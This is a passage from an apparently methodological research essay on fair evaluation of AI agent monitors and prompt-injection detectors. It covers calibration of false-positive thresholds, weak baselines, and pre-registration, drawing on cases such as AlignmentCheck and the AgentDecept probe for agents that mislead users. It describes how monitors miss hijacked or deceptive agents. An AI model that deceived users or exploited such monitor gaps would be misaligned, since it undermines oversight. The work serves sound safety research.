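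The simplest version of the third step sets the threshold so that the share of calibration runs above it equals the false-positive budget, α. With 100 safe runs and a 5% budget, the five highest scores are above the threshold. Because those runs are only a sample, the true false-positive rate will often be higher than 5%. Gao therefore asks for 95% confidence that the true rate is within the budget, which requires a minimum number of safe cases.

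Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m safe cases, which is the strictest threshold the calibration set can supply. It breaks the budget only if all m cases fall below the score that a share α of all safe cases exceed. If the cases are independent, this happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability at or below δ means

m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

With a 5% budget (α = 0.05) and a 5% allowed chance of breaking it (δ = 0.05), the calibration set needs at least 59 cases, because 58 leave a 5.1% chance of breaking the budget and 59 leave 4.8%. At the same δ, a 10% budget needs 29 cases and a 1% budget needs 299. With fewer cases, no score in the calibration set can serve as a threshold with the required confidence. Gao had only 23 cases in one of two prospective tests and so could not set a threshold there.

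A team with only the minimum number of safe cases must still set a very strict threshold. A new safe case has a 1/60 chance of scoring above the highest of 59 earlier ones, so a team that would accept 5% false alarms gets 1.7% on average and loses recall unnecessarily. With more calibration cases, the threshold can be lower at the same confidence. For high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 safe cases and had to use the highest score, for an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%. For refusals, Gao had 372 and could use the twelfth-highest score, for an average of 3.2%. If researchers calibrate a new monitor on several hundred safe runs and its baseline on sixty, the monitor will look better at the same nominal false-alarm limit even if the two are equally good.

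Using a different threshold rule for each method can also create a false gain. At the 10% budget, the refusal probe caught 77.8% of cases with Gao's confidence rule and 81.3% with a plain threshold that had no safety margin. The plain threshold also raised the false-positive rate from 8.7% to 11.4%. If a test used Gao's rule for the baseline and the plain threshold for the new method, it would show a gain of 3.5 points even if both were the same probe.

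Some monitors give only a few distinct scores, which makes it hard to place a threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts agent runs into a limited number of risk states. With a 10% false-positive budget, 25 of its 48 trained versions never raised an alarm in the test, so they had no false positives but also detected no failures. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest risk state so often that raising an alarm even in that state would have exceeded the budget.

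The confidence calculation also assumes that the calibration cases resemble the test cases. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's false-positive rate on those prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The linear probe on Llama-3 flagged 12.4% of the safe prompts and caught 88.0% of attacks. Recalibrating the same probe on real users' prompts reduced these rates to 3.0% and 68.3%, so the choice of calibration data accounted for about 20 points of recall.

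### When the realised rates differ

Locked thresholds rarely give two methods the same false-positive rate on the test data. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, the differences run in opposite directions at the two budgets:

| | Text baseline | Combined monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% budget: false-positive rate | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| 5% budget: recall | 37.7% | 64.2% |
| 10% budget: false-positive rate | 4.97% | 2.32% |
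| 10% budget: recall | 66.6% | 74.2% |

At the 5% budget, the combined monitor raised twice as many false alarms as the baseline. Lowering the baseline's threshold until it had the same false-alarm rate, 0.66%, could not reduce its recall below the current 37.7%, so the gain at that rate is at most 26 points. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor caught more than the baseline with fewer than half as many false alarms. Lowering the combined monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the baseline's 4.97% could not reduce its recall either, so the gain at that rate is at least 8 points on this test set.

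The comparison at the 5% budget is also fragile, because the baseline raised one false alarm and the combined monitor raised two, among about 300 safe requests. Both false-positive rates are far below 5%, so the comparison doesn't test how the monitors perform at that limit.

The refusal results are easier to interpret because the combined monitor had the lower false-positive rate at both budgets (2.4% against 4.7%, and 9.1% against 11.8%). At equal false-positive rates, its gains on this test would therefore be at least the 11 and 4 points reported, and they are better evidence than the larger 26-point gain.

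A small mismatch between the false-positive rates of a monitor and its baseline can greatly change the measured gain. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on Llama-2, MTK's recall on one family of attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms among 500 safe prompts. A baseline on the other side of such a jump would appear almost 90 points better or worse than the monitor.

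Researchers can check whether unequal false-alarm rates explain a gain by moving one threshold after the test until both methods raise the same number of false alarms. *NormDetect* (2026) applies this check to two detectors of machine-written text. The rival detector had flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents, 2.8 times the rate it was calibrated for. When NormDetect's threshold was lowered until it also flagged 21, the recalls were 61.2% and 60.3%, and the interval for the difference included zero. The moved threshold depends on the test data, so this result should be reported alongside the locked result and can't replace it.

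### Steps, runs and tasks

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, because one flagged step is often enough to raise an alarm for the whole run. If each step of a safe run has probability p of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this gives 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step run at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

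Suppose a new monitor scores each step and has a 5% false-positive rate per step, while its baseline reads the whole run once and has a 5% false-positive rate per run. Over ten independent steps, the new monitor would flag about 40% of safe runs and the baseline 5%. The new monitor would probably catch more unsafe runs too, simply because its false-positive rate per run is eight times as high.

Steps in the same run are seldom independent. Without that assumption, the rate per run can lie anywhere between p, if the false alarms all fall in the same runs, and n × p, if no two do. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per run, and two detectors can change places. Liu replayed correct solutions to 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, with no attacks present, and ran detectors on the 339 tool outputs. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of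 its outputs:

| Detector | Safe outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks far fewer tasks. Tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so if false alarms were independent, both detectors would block somewhat over 70% of tasks. ProtectAI v2 comes close to that, while Prompt Guard 1's false alarms evidently cluster in the same tasks. Someone choosing a detector for an agent would care about the share of tasks blocked, shown in the second column.

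The remedy is to calibrate on the unit that the alarm affects. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe output. To apply this definition, the researcher takes the highest score from each safe run and sets the threshold using those scores. The 59 cases in the formula are then 59 runs. Ten steps from each of six runs would not be enough, because steps from the same run are not independent.

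Whether a probe beats a baseline can depend on the false-positive rate at which they are compared. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents working with everyday apps mislead the user about what they did. They trained an activation probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on 37 runs that a language-model judge had labelled as containing one and 295 that it had not. The probe's AUROC is 0.979. Its recall is 18.9% (7 of the 37 runs) at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% (21 runs) at 2% and 100% at 5%. A baseline with 40% recall at both 1% and 2% would be 21 percentage points above the probe at the first rate and 17 points below it at the second.

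Zhang and colleagues count recall per run and false positives per turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a false-positive rate of 1% per turn could mean that anywhere from 1% to 16% of safe runs are flagged. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, it can be 0.979 only if the threshold with 18.9% recall flagged fewer than 3% of safe runs. (If that share is x, the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.811x.) In that case, the false alarms must be clustered in a few runs, and mixing units can't fully explain the low recall at a strict threshold. A baseline whose recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1% of runs would still have a different false-positive limit from the probe.

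### A calibrated threshold against a default one

Inventors usually set a new method's threshold on data similar to the test data, while a downloaded baseline comes with a default threshold, often a score of 0.5, chosen for other data. If the researcher calibrates only the new method, the two methods operate at different false-positive rates, and a comparison of accuracy or recall will mostly reflect that difference.

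Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, come close to this case with AEGIS, a detector that looks for planted instructions in a language model's activations. They set its threshold for 5% false positives on safe training data. They write that they tuned the thresholds of all methods to a common target, 1% unless stated otherwise, but also that three external classifiers kept their defaults. The test used eight kinds of attack on ordinary text tasks:

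| Detector | Threshold | Safe inputs flagged | Attacks missed, by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Calibrated | 2.9% | 0% to 0.2% |
| PromptGuard | Default | 92.6% | 0% |
| PIBert | Default | 79.0% | 0% |
| DeBERTa | Default | 0.6% | 36% to 99.5% |
| InjecGuard | Official release | 2.4% | 0% to 77% |

The text of the paper gives AEGIS's false-positive rate as 0.29%, but only 2.9% fits the accuracies in its results.

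PromptGuard's accuracy is 53.7%, against more than 98% for AEGIS. A detector that flags nearly everything will score about 50% on balanced data however well it ranks the inputs, so the 45-point gap is weak evidence about which method is better. A calibrated PromptGuard would probably still be less accurate than AEGIS. Liu tested the first version of the same classifier on emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and it caught 36.0% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On balanced data, those rates would give an accuracy of 67.5%, which is poor but 14 points higher than PromptGuard scored at its default threshold in Chen and colleagues' test.

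Besides the baselines with default thresholds, six others flagged between 21% and 82% of safe inputs, though they should have had the common false-positive target of 1%. For one of them, a filter based on how well GPT-2 predicts the text, the false-positive rate equals the miss rate on every kind of attack. This suggests that its threshold was set separately for each attack, at the point where the two error rates are equal.

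InjecGuard is the fairest baseline to compare with AEGIS, because their false-positive rates were almost the same. On four of the eight kinds of attack, their accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other, and InjecGuard is ahead on two. On the other four, InjecGuard missed between 29% and 77% of attacks, while AEGIS missed almost none. AEGIS therefore has a real advantage over InjecGuard on this test, although its training data included examples of one of those four kinds of attack. The unfair thresholds do exaggerate its lead over PromptGuard and PIBert.

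Testing a detector at its default threshold, like testing an untuned baseline, still shows how the product performs as shipped. But a claim that one method detects attacks better than another requires comparing both at the same false-positive rate. Recalibrating a baseline requires only some safe runs and no retraining, and it can also make the baseline look worse. PIGuard, one of the detectors Liu tested, caught about three quarters of the attacks on AgentDojo at its default threshold, but also flagged 20% of safe outputs. With its threshold set to flag 1% of safe outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks.

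## What pre-registration fixes, and the evidence from other sciences

A researcher who already has the scores can often report them as a large gain, a small gain or a loss by choosing a different baseline, threshold or unit of counting. With pre-registration, the researcher makes those choices before knowing which would look best.

### Predictions and afterthoughts

Suppose a new monitor beats a prompted language model but loses to a classifier on word counts. The researcher could leave the second comparison out of the paper, arguing that the classifier only picked up stock phrases in the benchmark. The argument may well be right, as it was for AgentDrift. But if the monitor had beaten the classifier, the same researcher would probably have reported the win and never looked for stock phrases. A reader of the paper can't tell whether the researcher came up with the argument before or after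 seeing the result.

A dated plan shows whether the researcher chose the baselines before seeing the results. If the plan lists word counts as a baseline and the monitor loses to them, the researcher has to report the loss, and can then explain it, making clear that the explanation came afterwards. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, trace the idea of planning first to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that researchers should pose a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it.

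Suppose a new monitor and five guard models are equally good, and each measured AUROC varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher who runs all five guards and reports only the lowest-scoring one can expect the new monitor to show a gain of about 0.023. If a pre-registered plan commits the researcher to one guard, or to reporting all five, the expected gain is zero.

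A reported gain combines the real difference, the difference in tuning and the difference in luck. A pre-registered plan acts mainly on luck, because it stops researchers from picking the comparison in which chance happened to favour them. It doesn't correct unequal tuning, since a baseline that got only one tuning trial is just as weak after registration.

### Four ways to record a plan

The protection also depends on who holds the plan and who reads it.

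| Form | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private plan | The researcher writes a plan and keeps it | Drifting from the plan without noticing | Others can't check its date or wording |
| Hashed file | The researcher publishes a fingerprint of the file now and the file itself later | Editing the plan unnoticed | Making several plans and revealing only the one that worked out |
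| Public registry | An outside organisation dates the plan and displays it | Hiding the plan or rival versions of it | Never reporting the results, or departing from the plan when nobody checks |
| Registered report | Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal accepts the paper before the results exist | Rejection because of the results, and design faults that the reviewers notice | Faults that they miss, and experiments run before submission |

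The fingerprint, or hash, is a string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, computes hashes automatically, so machine-learning researchers already have the tool. But Git lets whoever saves a file set its date, so the date is convincing only if an outside host received the file on that date.

Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, relied on Git in this way. An AI research agent working under Lu's direction tested whether ideas from physics could help shrink language models. Before each pilot, Lu saved a file with the hypothesis, metric, control baselines and the results that would count as success or failure. In one file, Lu predicted a score between 0.55 and 0.75. The measured score was 0.054, not reliably different from the scores of three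 simple baselines, so Lu reported a failure.

Lu also had a program that was meant to block publication of any result without an earlier plan. Four months after the first pilots, Lu discovered that the program wasn't connected to anything and found no sign that it ever had been. The dated files still showed what Lu had predicted, which is why Lu calls the timestamp "a record, not a gate". The plan also didn't prevent an ordinary mistake in the analysis. In another of the tests, an average of 84% of the text positions behind the published curves were empty padding. Once Lu excluded the padding, the type of curve that had fitted best in 15 of 16 cases fitted best in only 4, though the prediction also failed on a second registered criterion.

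Researchers can hide registrations they don't report if they use hashed files or some registries. OSF and AsPredicted, two registries that social scientists use, date a plan on submission but let the researcher keep it private. Someone could register ten comparisons, each with a different baseline, and publish only the one that came out well. That paper would match its plan. If all ten entries were public, a reader could find the other nine. Lu's solution is a catalogue that keeps abandoned studies on record. It contains eighteen finished studies, seventeen of which had negative results. Lu's paper gives these counts, although it describes only five of the studies in full.

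Plans written after a pilot are harder to spot. A researcher might try a monitor against six guards on a small sample and then register a test against the one that did worst. If the registered test uses fresh data, it measures the gain over that guard correctly. But a reader who doesn't know about the pilot will assume that the researcher chose the guard before seeing any results.

A registered report gives the strongest protection of the four. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. After the experiment, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but they may not reopen debate about the methods. Authors can add analyses if they label them as unplanned.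 When Chambers and Tzavella wrote their review, 295 journals offered the format and 483 completed papers had appeared.

### From psychology to machine learning

Even with a held-out test set, a machine-learning researcher can wait for the scores before deciding which metric or baseline to report.

NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. According to Hofman and colleagues, the organisers used "pre-registration" to mean what other sciences call a registered report, where reviewers accept a paper before the experiments take place. This format requires enough qualified reviewers to assess every plan. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues instead proposed a short template that someone only has to date.

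Researchers fill in the template in two stages. Before any training, they state the question, the data, the features, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before they score the model on the test data, they add the method, its settings, whether they have already seen the test data, and any departures from the first stage. Two stages suit machine learning because researchers rarely know at the start which type of model will work. They can also change a baseline after the first stage, as long as they report the change before they see the test scores.

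In the item on baselines, researchers state whether they will compare their method with other baselines and, if so, which ones. The sample answer, for predicting who survived the Titanic, is "Logistic regression with the same features". A researcher could give that answer in good faith and still run the logistic regression once on its default settings, while tuning the new method for weeks. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the template, lists this imbalance in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* among the problems that pre-registration is meant to reduce, but the item as worded doesn't cover it.

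Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six PhD students in machine learning. Each had a 90-minute online session to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to exact choices. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and that would have left open which result to report. Another registered one way of filling in missing values and later preferred a different one, but kept the original because of the plan.

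Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy were lower than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described steps such as changing the settings and testing again on the same data, even though they had just heard why this gives misleading results. Five of the six saw some value in the template.

The trial shows that a form makes people think about choices they would otherwise leave open, but doesn't by itself teach them why the test data must stay untouched. With six students and no comparison group, it can't show that registered results are more accurate. It also provides no evidence about baselines, because Hofman and colleagues left out the item on baselines, as they didn't expect the students to know the existing methods for the problem. That reason is sensible, but it points to a difficulty with the item, since naming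 a good baseline in advance takes knowledge of the field.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has much longer experience with registration. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain drug trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. By 2005, leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined how results changed over this period. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). For each trial, they recorded whether the treatment had a significant effect on the primary outcome, the one measure meant to decide whether the treatment works.

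| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop (p = 0.0005). But investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their data don't show that registration caused the drop.

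The timing of the registrations weakens the case further. Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication. According to their list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Many of these trials were probably under way before anyone registered them, although the investigators may not yet have known the results.

Comparing outcomes within the later trials is more informative. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, close to the 57% in the earlier period. This shows that earlier investigators had the opportunity to choose that way, though it doesn't prove that they did. In 7 of the 30 earlier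 trials, the published paper didn't identify a primary outcome.

### Registered reports in psychology

The difference in psychology is just as large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. It counted only the first hypothesis in each paper and found support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

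Registered reports include more replications than ordinary papers do, but this explains only a small part of the gap in positive results. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the analysis, from 2019, reports that 42 of 68 registered reports were replications, while none of the 142 ordinary papers were. A replication is more likely to fail if the original finding was a fluke. But even among the 26 registered reports on new questions, only 14 (54%) had a positive result.

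Other explanations are harder to rule out. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who know a journal will publish their study whatever the results may test riskier ideas. The format may also attract researchers who already reported their results carefully. Journals publish registered reports with negative results that they might otherwise have turned down. That corrects the published record but doesn't mean anyone analysed their data more honestly.

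Registration without a promise of publication appears to do less. In 193 psychology studies with an ordinary registered plan, just under 70% of results were positive, almost the same share as in 193 related studies without one. The registered studies had larger samples, which helps to detect real effects, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. These figures count many results per paper, so they aren't comparable with the 96%. They still suggest that much of the gap between registered reports and ordinary papers comes from the review and guaranteed publication, or from the kind of people and questions involved, rather than from the dated plan alone.

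### Outcomes switched despite registration

A plan may have little effect partly because few people compare it with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did so for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They listed the outcomes each team had specified before the trial began, using a published protocol or, if there was none, a registry entry, and then looked for each outcome in the paper.

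The papers correctly reported 76% of the trials' 97 primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring that these weren't in the original plan. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

Goldacre and colleagues counted an altered outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, whatever the reason for it. They followed the same rule in their own study, adding two measures to the original plan and identifying them as additions.

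The study also doesn't show how many of the changes made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the eight that had examined this question, switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often couldn't access the unreported outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected to the method because registry entries are often vague or out of date, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point about quality, since one trial had three different sets of outcomes across two registries and a protocol from the same period. But a vague or contradictory plan is a reason to write better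 plans, not an excuse for leaving readers unaware of a change. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but doing so took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

Dropping a registered baseline from a paper on monitors is much like dropping an outcome from a clinical trial report. Medical researchers still left out outcomes despite laws, a public registry and journals with stated reporting rules. Machine learning has far fewer of these safeguards, so a registered list of baselines will probably do little unless reviewers compare it with the results.

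### A registered baseline can still be weak

A pre-registered plan may contain the wrong comparison even if everyone follows and checks it. The evidence from medicine and psychology concerns outcomes and hypotheses. We can learn almost nothing from it about choosing a competing method as the baseline, because only 5 of Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials compared the treatment with another active treatment. The rest compared it with a placebo or usual care.

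A company testing its new drug against a rival drug can choose the rival and its dose. If the dose is too low, the rival drug won't work well, and if it's too high, patients will have more side effects and may stop taking it. Even if the company registers these choices in advance, assigns patients at random, keeps doctors and patients from knowing who gets which drug, and reports every planned outcome, its drug may look better only because of the rival's dose.

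The same can happen with a monitor. Chen and colleagues could have registered PromptGuard at its default threshold as a baseline for their detector AEGIS, and AEGIS would have shown the same gain. The researchers who compared their methods with a badly run baseline on MovieLens 10M could also have registered its published score in good faith, and their gains would have been just as misleading.

A plan also doesn't guarantee that researchers chose the baseline without knowing how it was likely to perform. On a public benchmark, the scores of well-known guards are often published before a new test begins, so a researcher can look up which guard did badly and register a comparison with it. Even without published scores, anyone who knows the field can guess that an old guard built for chat will do badly on agent traces. Registration prevents people from choosing a baseline by the results of the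 new test, but they may not need those results to find a weak one.

Pre-registration could even do harm if readers take the label as a mark of quality. Hofman and colleagues warn that it could become an unreliable signal of rigour, and Hullman calls it "an honor system". A careful unregistered comparison with a well-tuned baseline is better evidence about a monitor than a registered comparison with a poor baseline.

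The best reply is that someone other than the inventor can review the plan before the experiment. A specialist who sees an unusually low dose in a trial protocol can object while the dose can still be changed by editing a document. After the trial, correcting it would require a new trial, which the researchers would have good reason to resist. Reviewers of a monitor test could likewise ask for a calibrated threshold, a newer judge model or more tuning. Some journals review the methods after the experiment but without seeing the results, and Chambers and Tzavella note that reviewers can't improve the design by then.

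Some evidence suggests that early review improves methods in general. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed when they wrote, in which 353 scientists rated registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for methodological rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. Part of the difference in rigour may arise because more careful authors choose registered reports, and the scientists didn't rate the choice of comparator separately.

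Early review only works if the reviewers know what a strong baseline would be. In a young field, the people who know a guard model best are often its makers, and editors may not think to ask them. Oversights are also hard to correct, because once a journal has accepted a plan, its editors cannot reject the finished paper over new doubts about the method. A weak baseline that gets past the first review will therefore be published.

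## Detector tests that fixed their baselines in advance

Researchers have only begun to register tests of agent monitors. In 2026, Abbasi et al. and Gao each fixed a comparison between a monitor and its baselines before they had the results. Naagarajan and Streif also specified three tests in advance, but none was against step count, their best content-blind baseline. This is very little evidence, and it depends on the researchers' own records, because neither Abbasi et al. nor Gao names an outside registry that dated the plan.

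### Eight predictions about a released monitor

Abbasi and colleagues registered a plan for testing AlignmentCheck, the monitor prompt that Meta released. They ran it on two language models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5, and hashed the plan before the first call to either. The plan contained eight predictions:

| | Prediction | With Llama | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
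| M1 | The monitor works on AgentDojo and beats every detector trained on AgentDrift | Met (AUROC 0.930) | Met (0.934) |
| M2 | The monitor does no better than chance on AgentDojo | Not met | Not met |
| M3 | At 2% prevalence, precision is clearly below 50% on both benchmarks | Met (9.6% and 7.3%) | Not met (32.0% on AgentDojo, interval 20.3% to 59.1%) |
| M4 | An alarm rule or threshold doesn't carry over between the benchmarks | Met | Met |
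| M5 | The monitor flags fewer failed attacks than word counts trained on AgentDrift | Impossible to meet | Impossible to meet |
| M6 | Llama does better relative to Claude on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo | Yes, by 0.043 | (same comparison) |
| M7 | The two models give different verdicts on some prediction | Only on M3 | (same comparison) |
| M8 | Hiding all tool names changes the AUROC on AgentDrift by less than 0.05 | Not met (it fell by 0.091) | n/a |

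These predictions are not equally informative. M1 and M2 contradict each other, so at most one could come true. M1 was also easy to meet, because the monitor only had to beat trained detectors that did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues evidently knew this when they made the predictions, because M2 predicts that the monitor "also" fails to transfer. Still, an AUROC of 0.930 is far above what M1 required.

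M3 and M8 were riskier predictions, and each failed at least in part. AlignmentCheck depended more on tool names than Abbasi and colleagues had expected (M8), and its precision on AgentDojo with Claude was much better than they had predicted (M3). It caught almost the same share of hijacked runs with Claude (88.3%) as with Llama (90.0%), but it flagged only 3.8% of safe runs with Claude, compared with 17.3% with Llama. Abbasi and colleagues judge M3 on Llama, so it counts as met, and they report the Claude result beside it. A researcher who had not chosen the deciding model in advance could have reported either verdict.

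M6 concerns the unfair advantage that a Llama 3.3 70B model might have in judging the AgentDrift runs, since the same model wrote them. The result is consistent with this, but Abbasi and colleagues call it only an indication because the two models also differ in ability.

They amended the plan five times, and one of the amendments changed a baseline. The other four were procedural and give the monitor no obvious advantage: they set the budget and order of the Claude calls, corrected the number of calls with hidden tool names, changed the version of the software that ran Llama, and specified which calls to repeat to check consistency.

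The plans for the trained detectors give weaker protection. Abbasi and colleagues finished the plan for the transfer test after seeing its results, and wrote another after an independent reviewer had read early versions of most analyses. They disclose this and describe most of the results as re-runs. Only the monitor, AlignmentCheck, had a plan made before any of its results were known, so a comparison between it and a trained detector is prospective only for AlignmentCheck.

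### A baseline that never raised an alarm

In M5, the researchers predicted that AlignmentCheck would flag fewer of the 4,987 failed attacks on AgentDojo than a word-count classifier would. This was sensible, because a monitor that judges the agent's actions should not raise an alarm when the agent ignores text that an attacker planted in a tool's output. A word-count classifier may raise one anyway, because the attack text is still there.

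The registered baseline was the classifier trained on AgentDrift, with a threshold that flagged 80% of the hijacked runs in its training data. No AgentDojo run reached that threshold, so the baseline flagged no failed attacks. M5 was impossible to meet because it required a monitor to flag fewer failed attacks than the baseline.

The researchers noticed the problem because of the direction of their prediction. If they had instead predicted that AlignmentCheck would catch more hijacked runs than the word counts, a single catch would have been enough to meet the prediction. The table would have listed it as "met", and few readers would have asked how many runs the baseline had caught.

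Abbasi and colleagues chose a word-count classifier trained on AgentDojo itself as the replacement baseline. It flagged 30.8% of the failed attacks, while AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. The 95% interval for the classifier's lead is 0.6 to 18.6 percentage points over AlignmentCheck with Llama and 17.6 to 31.6 points over AlignmentCheck with Claude.

The researchers say they hashed this amendment before analysing any of the monitor's results. If so, they couldn't have known whether the monitor beat the new baseline when they chose it, but they could have known how the baseline itself behaved. A researcher who knows that a baseline flags 31% of failed attacks can more safely predict that the monitor will beat it than if the baseline flagged 3%.

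The new comparison also tests something different from M5, which concerned a classifier that had not been trained on AgentDojo. The replacement had been trained on AgentDojo's own attack strings, so M5 remains untested and the replacement's result has to be judged as a separate, partly prospective comparison.

Judged that way, the comparison holds up fairly well. AlignmentCheck caught about 90% of the hijacked runs, while the classifier's threshold was set to catch 80%, so AlignmentCheck didn't flag fewer failed attacks simply by flagging less of everything. The main weakness is that the classifier's safe training examples were all runs without any attack, so it couldn't learn to tell failed attacks from successful ones. Adding some failed attacks to its training data might have greatly reduced the 30.8% of failed attacks it flagged. A reader can conclude that AlignmentCheck with Claude tells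 failed from successful attacks better than a word-count classifier that wasn't trained on the difference. With Llama, the evidence for the same claim is thin because the interval almost reaches zero.

### Two tests with a locked threshold

Gao fixed more of the comparison in advance than Abbasi and colleagues did, including the minimum number of cases. The test on AgentDojo used 119 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attack, and an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model attempted each case ten times. Before the test, Gao also fixed the probe, the text baseline, the rule for the threshold and the decision to count results by case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did.

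Gao also required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, and recall of at least 80% at both the 5% and the 10% false-alarm budget. The test produced only 38 such cases. Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient" and didn't run any more.

The two missing cases couldn't have rescued the monitor:

| Method | Unsafe cases caught, 5% budget | False alarms | Unsafe cases caught, 10% budget | False alarms |
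|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Main probe | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Probe and text combined | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Secondary probe | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

Even if the main probe had caught two more cases at the 5% budget, its recall would have been 4 of 40, or 10%. Adding the probe to the text baseline brought no gain at either budget. At 10%, the combination caught exactly the same unsafe cases as the text baseline alone. Gao had reason to expect this because the combination had already scored slightly lower than the text baseline in cross-validation, but Gao ran the locked test anyway.

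The secondary probe averages the activations over the whole request, while the main probe reads only the last token. The secondary probe had the highest AUROC in the test, 0.922, but caught nothing at the 5% budget. Gao set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases, scoring each case by its highest-scoring safe attempt, and no unsafe attempt in the test scored above that threshold. The probe ranked most unsafe attempts above most safe ones, but a few safe attempts scored higher than all the unsafe ones. With 0 of 38 caught, the true recall could still be as high as about 9%.

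Gao had registered the averaged probe as secondary, so the main result remained the one with an AUROC of 0.803. Without a plan, a researcher could have made the averaged probe's AUROC of 0.922 the headline result and reported a gain of 0.136 over the text baseline's 0.786. That comparison would be wrong as well as selective, because 0.922 is calculated over single attempts and 0.786 over whole cases.

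The choice of unit would have given just as much freedom. When Gao later recalculated the results with only one attempt per case, the text baseline's recall at the 5% budget rose from 5.3% to 35.7%, and the combined monitor's rose from 2.6% to 14.3%. The recalculation included only 14 unsafe cases, but it favoured the baseline by 21 points, whereas the registered comparison had shown almost no difference.

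At the 10% budget, all the methods except the secondary probe raised false alarms on 19% to 20% of the safe cases. Gao calculates that the main probe would have had a 0.17% chance of doing this badly if the calibration and test cases were alike. The two sets evidently differed, even though both came from the same benchmark.

Gao's second prospective test used ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent operates customer-management software through a browser. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, fewer than the minimum for either budget, so the locked rule set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao left the results for both budgets blank, although a reported false-positive rate of zero would have been true.

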